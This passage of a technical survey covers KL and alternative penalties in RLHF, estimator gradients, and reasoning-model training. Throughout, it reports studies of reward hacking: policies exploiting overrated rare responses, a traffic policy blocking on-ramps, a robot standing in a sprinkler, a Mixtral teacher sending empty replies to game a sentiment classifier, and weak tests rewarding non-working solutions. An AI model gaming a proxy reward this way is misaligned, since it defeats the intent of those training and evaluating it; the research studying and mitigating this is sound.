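This guarantee compares the policy with π*, not with the response that has the highest true reward. If the reference gives that response probability p, always choosing it has a penalised value of r_max − β·log(1/p). The mean reward of π* is therefore at most β·log(1/p) below r_max. Setting β to ε/log(1/p) limits this gap to ε, but 1/(βε) then equals log(1/p)/ε², and the advantage disappears.

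The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the ratings are right on average, and that the reference covers the responses well. With good coverage, an estimate whose average error is small under the reference cannot be badly wrong about any single response. Zhao and colleagues rely on this in a procedure that collects data in two rounds, first from the reference and then from a policy trained on the first round's ratings. If the data are comparisons instead of ratings, the amount needed also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because it is hard to infer the size of a large difference from labellers' choices. Most accounts attribute over-optimisation to systematic errors far from the training data, which these assumptions exclude.

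### Rare responses with enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write an imperfect proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and ask whether raising U also raises V. The answer depends partly on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e⁻ᵃᵗ for every positive a. Log-normal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

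Take a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference and a proxy reward of one million, although it is no better than the others. Raising its probability to one in ten thousand adds about 100 to the mean proxy reward. The divergence is

0.0001·log(100) + 0.9999·log(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0004 nats

The policy still behaves like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its true utility hardly changes.

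Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean. For any target, some policy has a mean proxy reward above it with a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct this policy, choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. Together they now contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the mean. The divergence is at most about

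(c/t)·log(1/P(U > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, whereas for an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not vanish. If V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence cannot change its mean much, so these policies get a huge proxy reward but have roughly the same utility as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

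The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training finds them. They are also not optimal under the ordinary penalty. In the example, a policy that always gives the overrated response has a divergence of only 13.8 nats. This is negligible beside a reward of one million, so the optimal policy gives that response almost every time. In the heavy-tailed case, Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence would probably both grow without limit, and that utility might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a target of 10 nats. At that target, a policy in the example could give the overrated response 76% of the time.

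The problem also arises only if training samples the response. A run of 256,000 samples, the length of InstructGPT's, has only a 23% chance of including a response that occurs once in a million samples. Developers can also avoid the problem by bounding the reward, but clipping introduces errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits.

### Light-tailed errors and tests of reward models

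The positive theorem of Kwa and colleagues assumes that X and V are light-tailed and independent under the reference, and that V has no upper limit. Then the mean utility of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence makes this easy to see, because the tilting factor splits in two:

exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β)

The optimum therefore has the same distribution of V as if training had used V alone. As the previous section showed for independent normal noise, such an error slows the gain in utility per nat but does not reverse it. (The factors must have finite averages, which fails at small β for exactly exponential tails, so the theorem needs slightly thinner ones.)

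Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where utility V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The error has standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. If one keeps only responses above a rising threshold, mean utility falls back to zero, the reference's average. Tilting does somewhat better, but mean utility approaches 1 as β shrinks instead of growing without limit.

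To find out which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models: Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

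Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail of the reward distribution, so the team also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model scores too highly. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it cannot rule out more exploitable sequences.

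Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, yet Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to dependence between error and utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. Their positive theorem supports this conclusion, because utility rises in it as the penalty weakens.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

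The KL divergence is small in the one-in-a-million example because it averages the logarithm of π/π_ref. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1, with y from π

The table applies both to the overrated response.

| New probability | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 100 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 0.08 | 100 |
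| 0.5 | about 500,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

For any reward whose standard deviation σ under the reference is finite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ·√χ²

A heavy-tailed reward with finite variance therefore cannot produce an arbitrarily large gain at a small χ². Here σ is 1,000, and every row of the table reaches the limit almost exactly. But the penalty's coefficient must suit the size of the errors. With a coefficient of 1, the objective is about 10⁶·q − 10⁶·q², where q is the probability of the overrated response, and it is largest at q = 0.5.

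Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this reply to Kwa and colleagues with the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) and has the KL divergence as a limiting case. For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a bound on a Rényi divergence keeps the mean reward finite where a bound on KL does not. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, higher-order Rényi penalties inflated the tail less than KL did and kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement. The proof bounds the proxy reward a policy can collect but does not show that its true reward improves.

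### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which the true reward must improve. They assume that the proxy has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let G be the new policy's mean proxy reward. They prove that

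gain in true reward ≥ (G − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ

Here χ² compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies encounter over time. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares action probabilities in each state. The two comparisons are equivalent if a response is a single action, but in a long task, slight changes to each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference but left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties on average differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

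They compared the penalties in five environments, each with a flaw in its proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, which the policy raised by blocking motorway on-ramps.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one.
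- In a gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. Occupancy covers both states and actions.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
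| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that unpenalised training caused. Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy helped in all four environments where the two differ, and in glucose control it accounted for almost all of the improvement. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. With action probabilities, KL did slightly better in three of the five environments. In RLHF, χ² was ahead by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients. A wider range would help developers, who would not have the true reward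 that the study used to pick each best coefficient.

Occupancy is harder to penalise than action probabilities because the ratio of two occupancy measures can't be computed directly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and derived the ratio from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network had too few updates to keep up with the policy, so the policy still visited situations that the reference never reached. More updates reduced those visits.

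Liu and colleagues also replaced the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy. Such a reward equals ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part W that does not correlate with the proxy. A gain of G in the proxy uses up G² of the χ² divergence, which leaves at most √(χ² − G²) by which the mean of W can fall. So

gain in true reward ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

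With ρ = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.44, this guarantees a gain of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 under the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive only when G² exceeds (1 − ρ²)·χ², so the exact version guarantees a larger gain but not in more cases.

In experiments on the same five environments, policies trained for the worst case had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison favours the method because the method optimises worst-case return. The main practical difficulty is setting ρ, which a developer can at best estimate roughly. Liu and colleagues used a search to choose 0.4 for RLHF and 0.9 for glucose control.

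### Preference optimisation with a χ² term

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, brought χ² to training on a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

This corresponds to penalising the sum of the KL divergence and half the χ² divergence. The KL term keeps every probability positive, which is needed for the derivation of DPO to carry over.

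If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty multiplies a response's reference probability by at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. An overrated response with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most 11 in a million under the mixed penalty, but about 2% under the KL penalty.

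The χ² divergence also limits how much a reward estimate's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. If the estimate has a mean squared error of e² on responses from the reference, its average error on responses from π is at most e·√(1 + χ²). A χ² penalty can therefore offset this extra error. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy that training might choose.

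One of the paper's examples has a safe response with a true reward of 0.5 and two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0. The reference policy gives the safe response probability 0.5 and each rare one 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The remaining probability goes to a worthless response. The rare responses may well be missing from the data, so the fitted reward can be wrong about which of them is better. When it is, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO gives the bad rare response about half the probability, while χPO gives it less than 1%. Raising β to 0.15 cuts DPO's figure to under 3%, so a stronger KL penalty helps here, but the paper also has a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every β.

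The team tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

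In the first row, which uses DPO's usual setting, the methods do about equally well. χPO is much less sensitive to a small β or to long training. But the same β constrains χPO more strongly, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy, so the table does not compare the methods at equal distances from it.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the mixed optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for general preferences. The amount of data the χPO guarantee requires also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on unknown quantities. Lambert observes that alternatives to the KL penalty often appear in one paper and disappear from the next in the same line of research.

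### Closeness to a learned imitator

A reference policy can also imperfectly imitate the people whose text it learned from. Its developers may trust those people, but the penalty measures distance from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the imitation while doing things those people would never do.

The KL divergence allows this because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. Training on the person's behaviour minimises the divergence from the person to the imitator, which here is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

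Cohen and colleagues show that the problem can persist even with an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, another fits equally well because it behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximises reward. If the second program is b bits longer, it has at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the first. After the event, a policy can therefore switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most b·log 2 nats, however many actions follow. For b = 20, this limit is about 14 nats.

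More training data hardly helps, because the bound does not depend on the amount of data. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. A χ² penalty for the same switch would be far larger, up to 2ᵇ − 1, or about a million for b = 20, but it too would apply only once.

The theorem describes an ideal that nobody can compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real model. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation, with an unmodified copy as the student. The reward was a small classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They had trouble tuning a fixed penalty per token, so they built a network whose divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit.

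With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy, which played the teacher, learned to send empty replies. The student's replies then became empty too, and the classifier scored each one a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. The policy used most of its budget on the first few, after which further empty turns were likely under the original model too. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

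Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty turns as shorter ones, even though their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

A KL divergence of ten nats from the reference is enough for a policy to always show behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, and infer that Mixtral overestimates the probability of such simple behaviour. But Mixtral imitates a wide range of text, not a set of trusted teachers, and some of that text may well contain broken transcripts with blank turns. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's assumption that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple for reasons other than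 maximising reward.

The team does not recommend replacing KL with just any other measure. A limit on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes) would be worse. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference perfectly copies a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the reference gives zero probability.

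Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability if the set is large enough, but they know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

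## Estimating the penalty and its gradient, 2024 to 2026

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so a training program has to estimate the KL penalty from the few responses it samples. In 2025 several teams pointed out that some widely used programs estimate the divergence correctly but compute its gradient incorrectly. Those programs train toward a different optimum from the one their developers intended.

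### Three estimates from one sample

Most programs use one of three formulas from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y sampled from the policy, let δ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). Then

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½(log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the familiar log-ratio, which has the right average but can be negative for a single response. k3 adds δ − 1, which averages to zero under the policy because Σ π·(π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. Its average is therefore also right, and it is never negative, because log δ never exceeds δ − 1. k2 is never negative either, but its average is generally wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives that average as half the variance of log δ plus half the square of the KL divergence.

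The table applies the formulas to the earlier example of a policy that has almost stopped giving answer C. The reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the policy is (0.69, 0.30, 0.01).

| Response | Policy | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | −3.0 | 4.5 | 16.0 |
| Average | | | 0.192 | 0.081 | 0.192 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.59 |

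Schulman introduced k3 to reduce noise, and tested it on two normal distributions of equal variance. With a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. With a true divergence of 0.5 nats, all three standard deviations were between 1.7 and 2 times the true value, and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

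In the table, however, k3 is the noisiest of the three. Answer C supplies 83% of its average, and a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no C, in which case k3 averages only about 0.03. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normal distributions, the variance of k3 is infinite unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. They tested a policy with a standard deviation one fifth of the reference's, where the true divergence is 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, while k1 was always within 0.01 of the true value. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the variance of k3 is finite, but reinforcement learning tends to narrow the policy, and k3 does badly when the policy is much narrower than the reference.

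Summing over the vocabulary at each position of a sampled response gives the exact next-token divergence at that position, which removes part of the sampling noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops a Rao–Blackwellised estimator of this type. The estimator needs both models' full next-token distributions, which take more memory than one log-probability per token.

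### Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

A training program can use an estimate k in two ways. It can subtract β·k from the reward, as OpenAI did with k1 for InstructGPT. The policy gradient then treats k as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π. Alternatively, the program can add β·k to the loss and differentiate k itself, as DeepSeek's GRPO does with k3.

The difference matters because the parameters affect the average of k in two ways. They change the value of k for a given response, and they change how often that response turns up. By the product rule,

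∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

A KL estimate k placed in the loss contributes only E[∇k], because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Placed in the reward, it contributes only E[k·∇log π]. Either way, one of the gradient's two terms is missing, so an estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient.

For k1, the reference does not depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise and no restraint, and its gradient doesn't even involve the reference. The part that k1 contributes in the reward is the whole of the true gradient:

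∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[−log δ·∇log π]

For k2, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = −log δ·∇log π. If the response is treated as a single action, k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, sample by sample, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Liu and colleagues present this equivalence as new, but Tang and Munos (2025) derived the unbiased gradient of k2 a few months earlier in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and *KDRL* (2025) also states it.

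For k3, the derivative is (1 − δ)·∇log π. Its average is

E[(1 − δ)·∇log π] = −Σ π_ref·∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL, although its developers chose k3 as an estimate of the reverse KL. The next table shows the weight that multiplies ∇log π for each response in the example. Training lowers the probability of responses with a positive weight and raises the probability of those with a negative weight.

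| Estimate and place | Weight | A | B | C | Divergence it reduces on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | −log δ | 0.32 | 0 | −3.0 | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| k3 in loss | 1 − δ | 0.28 | 0 | −19 | KL(π_ref‖π) |
| k3 in reward | δ − 1 − log δ | 0.05 | 0 | 16.0 | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) |

Using k3 in the loss pushes a sample of C back toward the reference more than six times as strongly as the true gradient would. When the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, the k3 weight cannot exceed 1. For example, if training has raised a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the true weight is 6.2 and the k3 weight is 0.998.

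This weakness can matter a great deal when a reward model overrates a rare response. Suppose the response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy gives the overrated response a probability of 0.7% under the usual penalty and about 50% under the forward KL, using the formula β·π_ref/(Λ − r) derived earlier.

Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 incidental. Schulman had noted that −log δ + λ(δ − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence for any λ, and chose λ = 1 to keep the estimate from going negative. When the estimator is used as a loss term, its average gradient is λ·∇KL(π_ref‖π), so λ, which was meant only to reduce noise, sets the strength of the penalty.

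Putting k3 in the reward is worse. This subtracts 16β from the reward when the policy answers C, which it already does too rarely, so training makes C rarer still. When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences in the last row of the table almost cancel, and the penalty barely restrains the policy. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the full product rule, and for C the weights 16.0 and −19 add to the correct −3.0.

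### Tokens and later tokens

Programs usually compute the estimate for each token and add the results. The choice of a token also affects the text that follows, and with it the divergence at later positions. The correct gradient for a whole response is

E[Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ)·Σₛ₌ₜ… log(π(yₛ)/π_ref(yₛ))]

where the inner sum runs from token t to the end, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A penalty in the reward includes the later terms if the program adds up future rewards to compute each token's advantage. A penalty in the loss keeps only the term for token t.

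As in the earlier example with "Yes" and "No", leaving out the later terms moves the optimum slightly, so k2 in the loss is no longer equivalent to k1 in the reward once each token is a separate action. With k3, the loss reduces a forward KL at each position but averages over text that the policy wrote. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that its gradient is not even part of the gradient of any standard divergence over whole responses.

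### Experiments with fresh samples

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on problems with 100 possible actions, where they could compute the right answer. Minimising k1 as a loss made the divergence drift upward. When the objective combined a reward with a KL penalty, the correct gradient moved the policy closer to the tilted reference as the number of samples grew, whereas putting k3 in the loss moved it to the forward-KL optimum.

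Tang and Munos then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics prompts. With β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of KL as using the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy had not moved far enough for the difference to matter, which fits the earlier result that the two directions agree for small changes. Using k1 in the loss led to the most KL for a given reward.

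The gradients behaved very differently when the team trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it. The correct gradient for each token steadily reduced KL(π‖π_ref), and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The experiment had no reward and measured the divergence that k3 does not target, so it shows that the gradients differ, but not that k3 produces a worse model.

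Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics prompts, sampling a new batch for every update. Their main runs used a strong penalty (β = 0.5). The table gives average percentage scores on benchmarks in mathematics and in general reasoning.

| Penalty | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general | 7B, maths | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
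| None | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As the theory predicts, training with k1 in the loss scored much like training with no penalty. In the larger model, k1 also made the policy jump suddenly away from the reference late in training, which the team attributes to noise. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made training steadier, but it scored slightly lower. The choice between k2 and k3 mattered far less here than the choice to use such a strong penalty at all.

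The clearest evidence that the choice of estimator and its placement affect the final model comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, including the Llama runs at every β except 0.1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

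k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable choice. With Qwen and β = 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. In a shorter test with Qwen, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone, which supports the view that the incomplete gradient caused the weaker results.

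The runs used the same β but were not matched on KL divergence, and a smaller β gave better scores with either method. Some of the gain could therefore come from how strongly each method held the policy back. Moving the penalty from the loss to the reward also brings in each token's effect on later tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' entropy and forward KL but could not explain the gap with either. In a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, using no penalty gave the best result.

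The k3 estimate can also fail numerically when it is computed from a whole response. A log-ratio of 10 nats, or 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens, makes δ about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes this problem in models that do not generate text one token at a time. It compares the three estimates on Sudoku puzzles, finds that the choice is crucial for stable learning, and adopts k2.

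### Samples from an older policy

When a program takes several gradient steps on one batch, the responses come from an older policy, π_old, but the penalty is an average over the current policy, π. According to PyTorch's documentation, its k3 token estimate remains non-negative on tokens that were not sampled from the current policy, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence. Multiplying by the importance weight w = π/π_old corrects this mismatch. PPO already applies this weight to the advantage, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted too. GRPO applies it to the reward term but not to the KL term, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

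Their corrected estimate is w·k3. Since w also depends on the parameters, its gradient has two parts:

∇(w·k3) = w·k3·∇log π + w·(1 − δ)·∇log π = −w·log δ·∇log π

The terms in δ cancel, leaving the correct weight for the reverse KL. The correction therefore fixes both the direction of the divergence and the mismatch between policies. It changes the gradient even on the first step, when w is 1 for every response, if the software differentiates w.

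DeepSeek adopted this correction for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that it makes the gradient unbiased and helps training converge stably. The paper contrasts it with the original k3 particularly for sampled tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, like answer C with its weight of −19.

The correction works one token at a time, so it ignores that the older policy also wrote the preceding text, and it omits the effect on later tokens. Correcting for a whole response requires multiplying all its token ratios, and a ratio of 1.02 on each of 300 tokens gives a product of about 380. Shah and colleagues therefore regard the exact correction as too noisy for long responses.

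Putting k1 in the loss is also harmful when the samples are old, because minimising the average of log π over responses from π_old makes those responses less likely and so pushes the policy away from π_old. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw k1 in the loss cause more instability when they took several steps per batch.

They also trained models asynchronously, on responses from policies several updates old. None of the four placements gives an exact gradient in this setting, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable for Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Runs with no penalty, k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward were unstable. On the mathematics task, k1 in the reward again produced the better final model. The penalty helped stability in these runs, although leaving it out had worked better in the code experiment with fresh samples.

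Zhang and colleagues built their correction into a wider method, regularised policy gradient (RPG), which derives the weights from the chosen objective. With a reverse KL penalty toward π_old, each sample's weight is

w·(r − β·log w)

In their experiments, π_old is both the sampling policy and the reference policy. They periodically replace it with the current policy, so the penalty limits only how fast the policy changes.

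The team trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. After 400 steps, GRPO scored 38% on the 2024 problems and 34% on the 2025 problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, scored 54% and 45%. Two versions of RPG treated the weight as a constant during differentiation. The one with the reverse KL scored 57% and 51%, and the one with the forward KL scored 59% and 48%. The RPG runs also used a moving reference, a different form of clipping and DAPO's prompt filtering, so RPG's gain over GRPO cannot be attributed to the missing importance weight alone.

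## Reasoning models trained with no reference or a reset one, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models learn mostly from verifiable rewards, which are given by checking, for example, whether a final answer is correct or a test passes. Many developers who train on such rewards no longer penalise distance from a fixed reference policy. Some have dropped the KL penalty, while others keep it but update the reference during training.

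### Which recipes kept the penalty

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes from 2025, have no KL penalty and rely on clipping, according to the review of recipes in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* by Huang and colleagues. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the open models GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 were also trained without a KL penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for agents that work through a command line, also uses clipping and no KL penalty.

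The usual argument for removing the KL penalty is that a model moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers argue in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) that this applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. They started from a model that could already reason coherently and found that a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) stabilised training and kept the model's responses varied.

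DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but changed the reference during training. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath (2024) updated the reference whenever it retrained the reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) updated it periodically. Ackermann and colleagues count Kimi K2 among the models that still use a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues describe its training more precisely as using a squared loss that anchors the policy to a recent version of itself, so Kimi K2 has no fixed reference either.

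### Why verifiable rewards weaken the case for the penalty

The most common reason for the penalty was that a reward model may be accurate only near the text it was trained on. This reason does not apply to a program that checks a final answer against the known correct one, because the program stays accurate however the policy writes. Dropping the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every response.

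When a policy drifts from a fixed reference, the total KL penalty grows with response length. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that would subtract 2 from the objective, twice the usual reward for a correct answer.

In principle, a policy can become reliably correct with much less drift. Keeping only the reference's correct responses gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats if the reference is correct 10% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it is correct once in a million attempts. At β = 0.02, the penalty for 13.8 nats is only 0.28. In practice, training moves the policy further than this, partly through changes that do not affect correctness.

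*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a reverse KL penalty inherently confines the policy to reasoning that the reference already supports, and so limits its performance. This claim is too strong for the penalised optimum, as the one-in-a-million case illustrates. A training run may never sample such a rare response, but in that case it could not learn from the response even without a penalty.

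Verifiable rewards can also be wrong. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generated thousands of command-line tasks with automatic tests and used a language model to audit them. The audit flagged 76.4% of the tasks for tests too weak to enforce the correct solution, and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files. The team repaired the faulty tasks it could and discarded the rest. If such tasks were left in training, a policy could earn full reward for solutions that do not work, and the original argument for a KL penalty would apply again.

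### Resetting the reference

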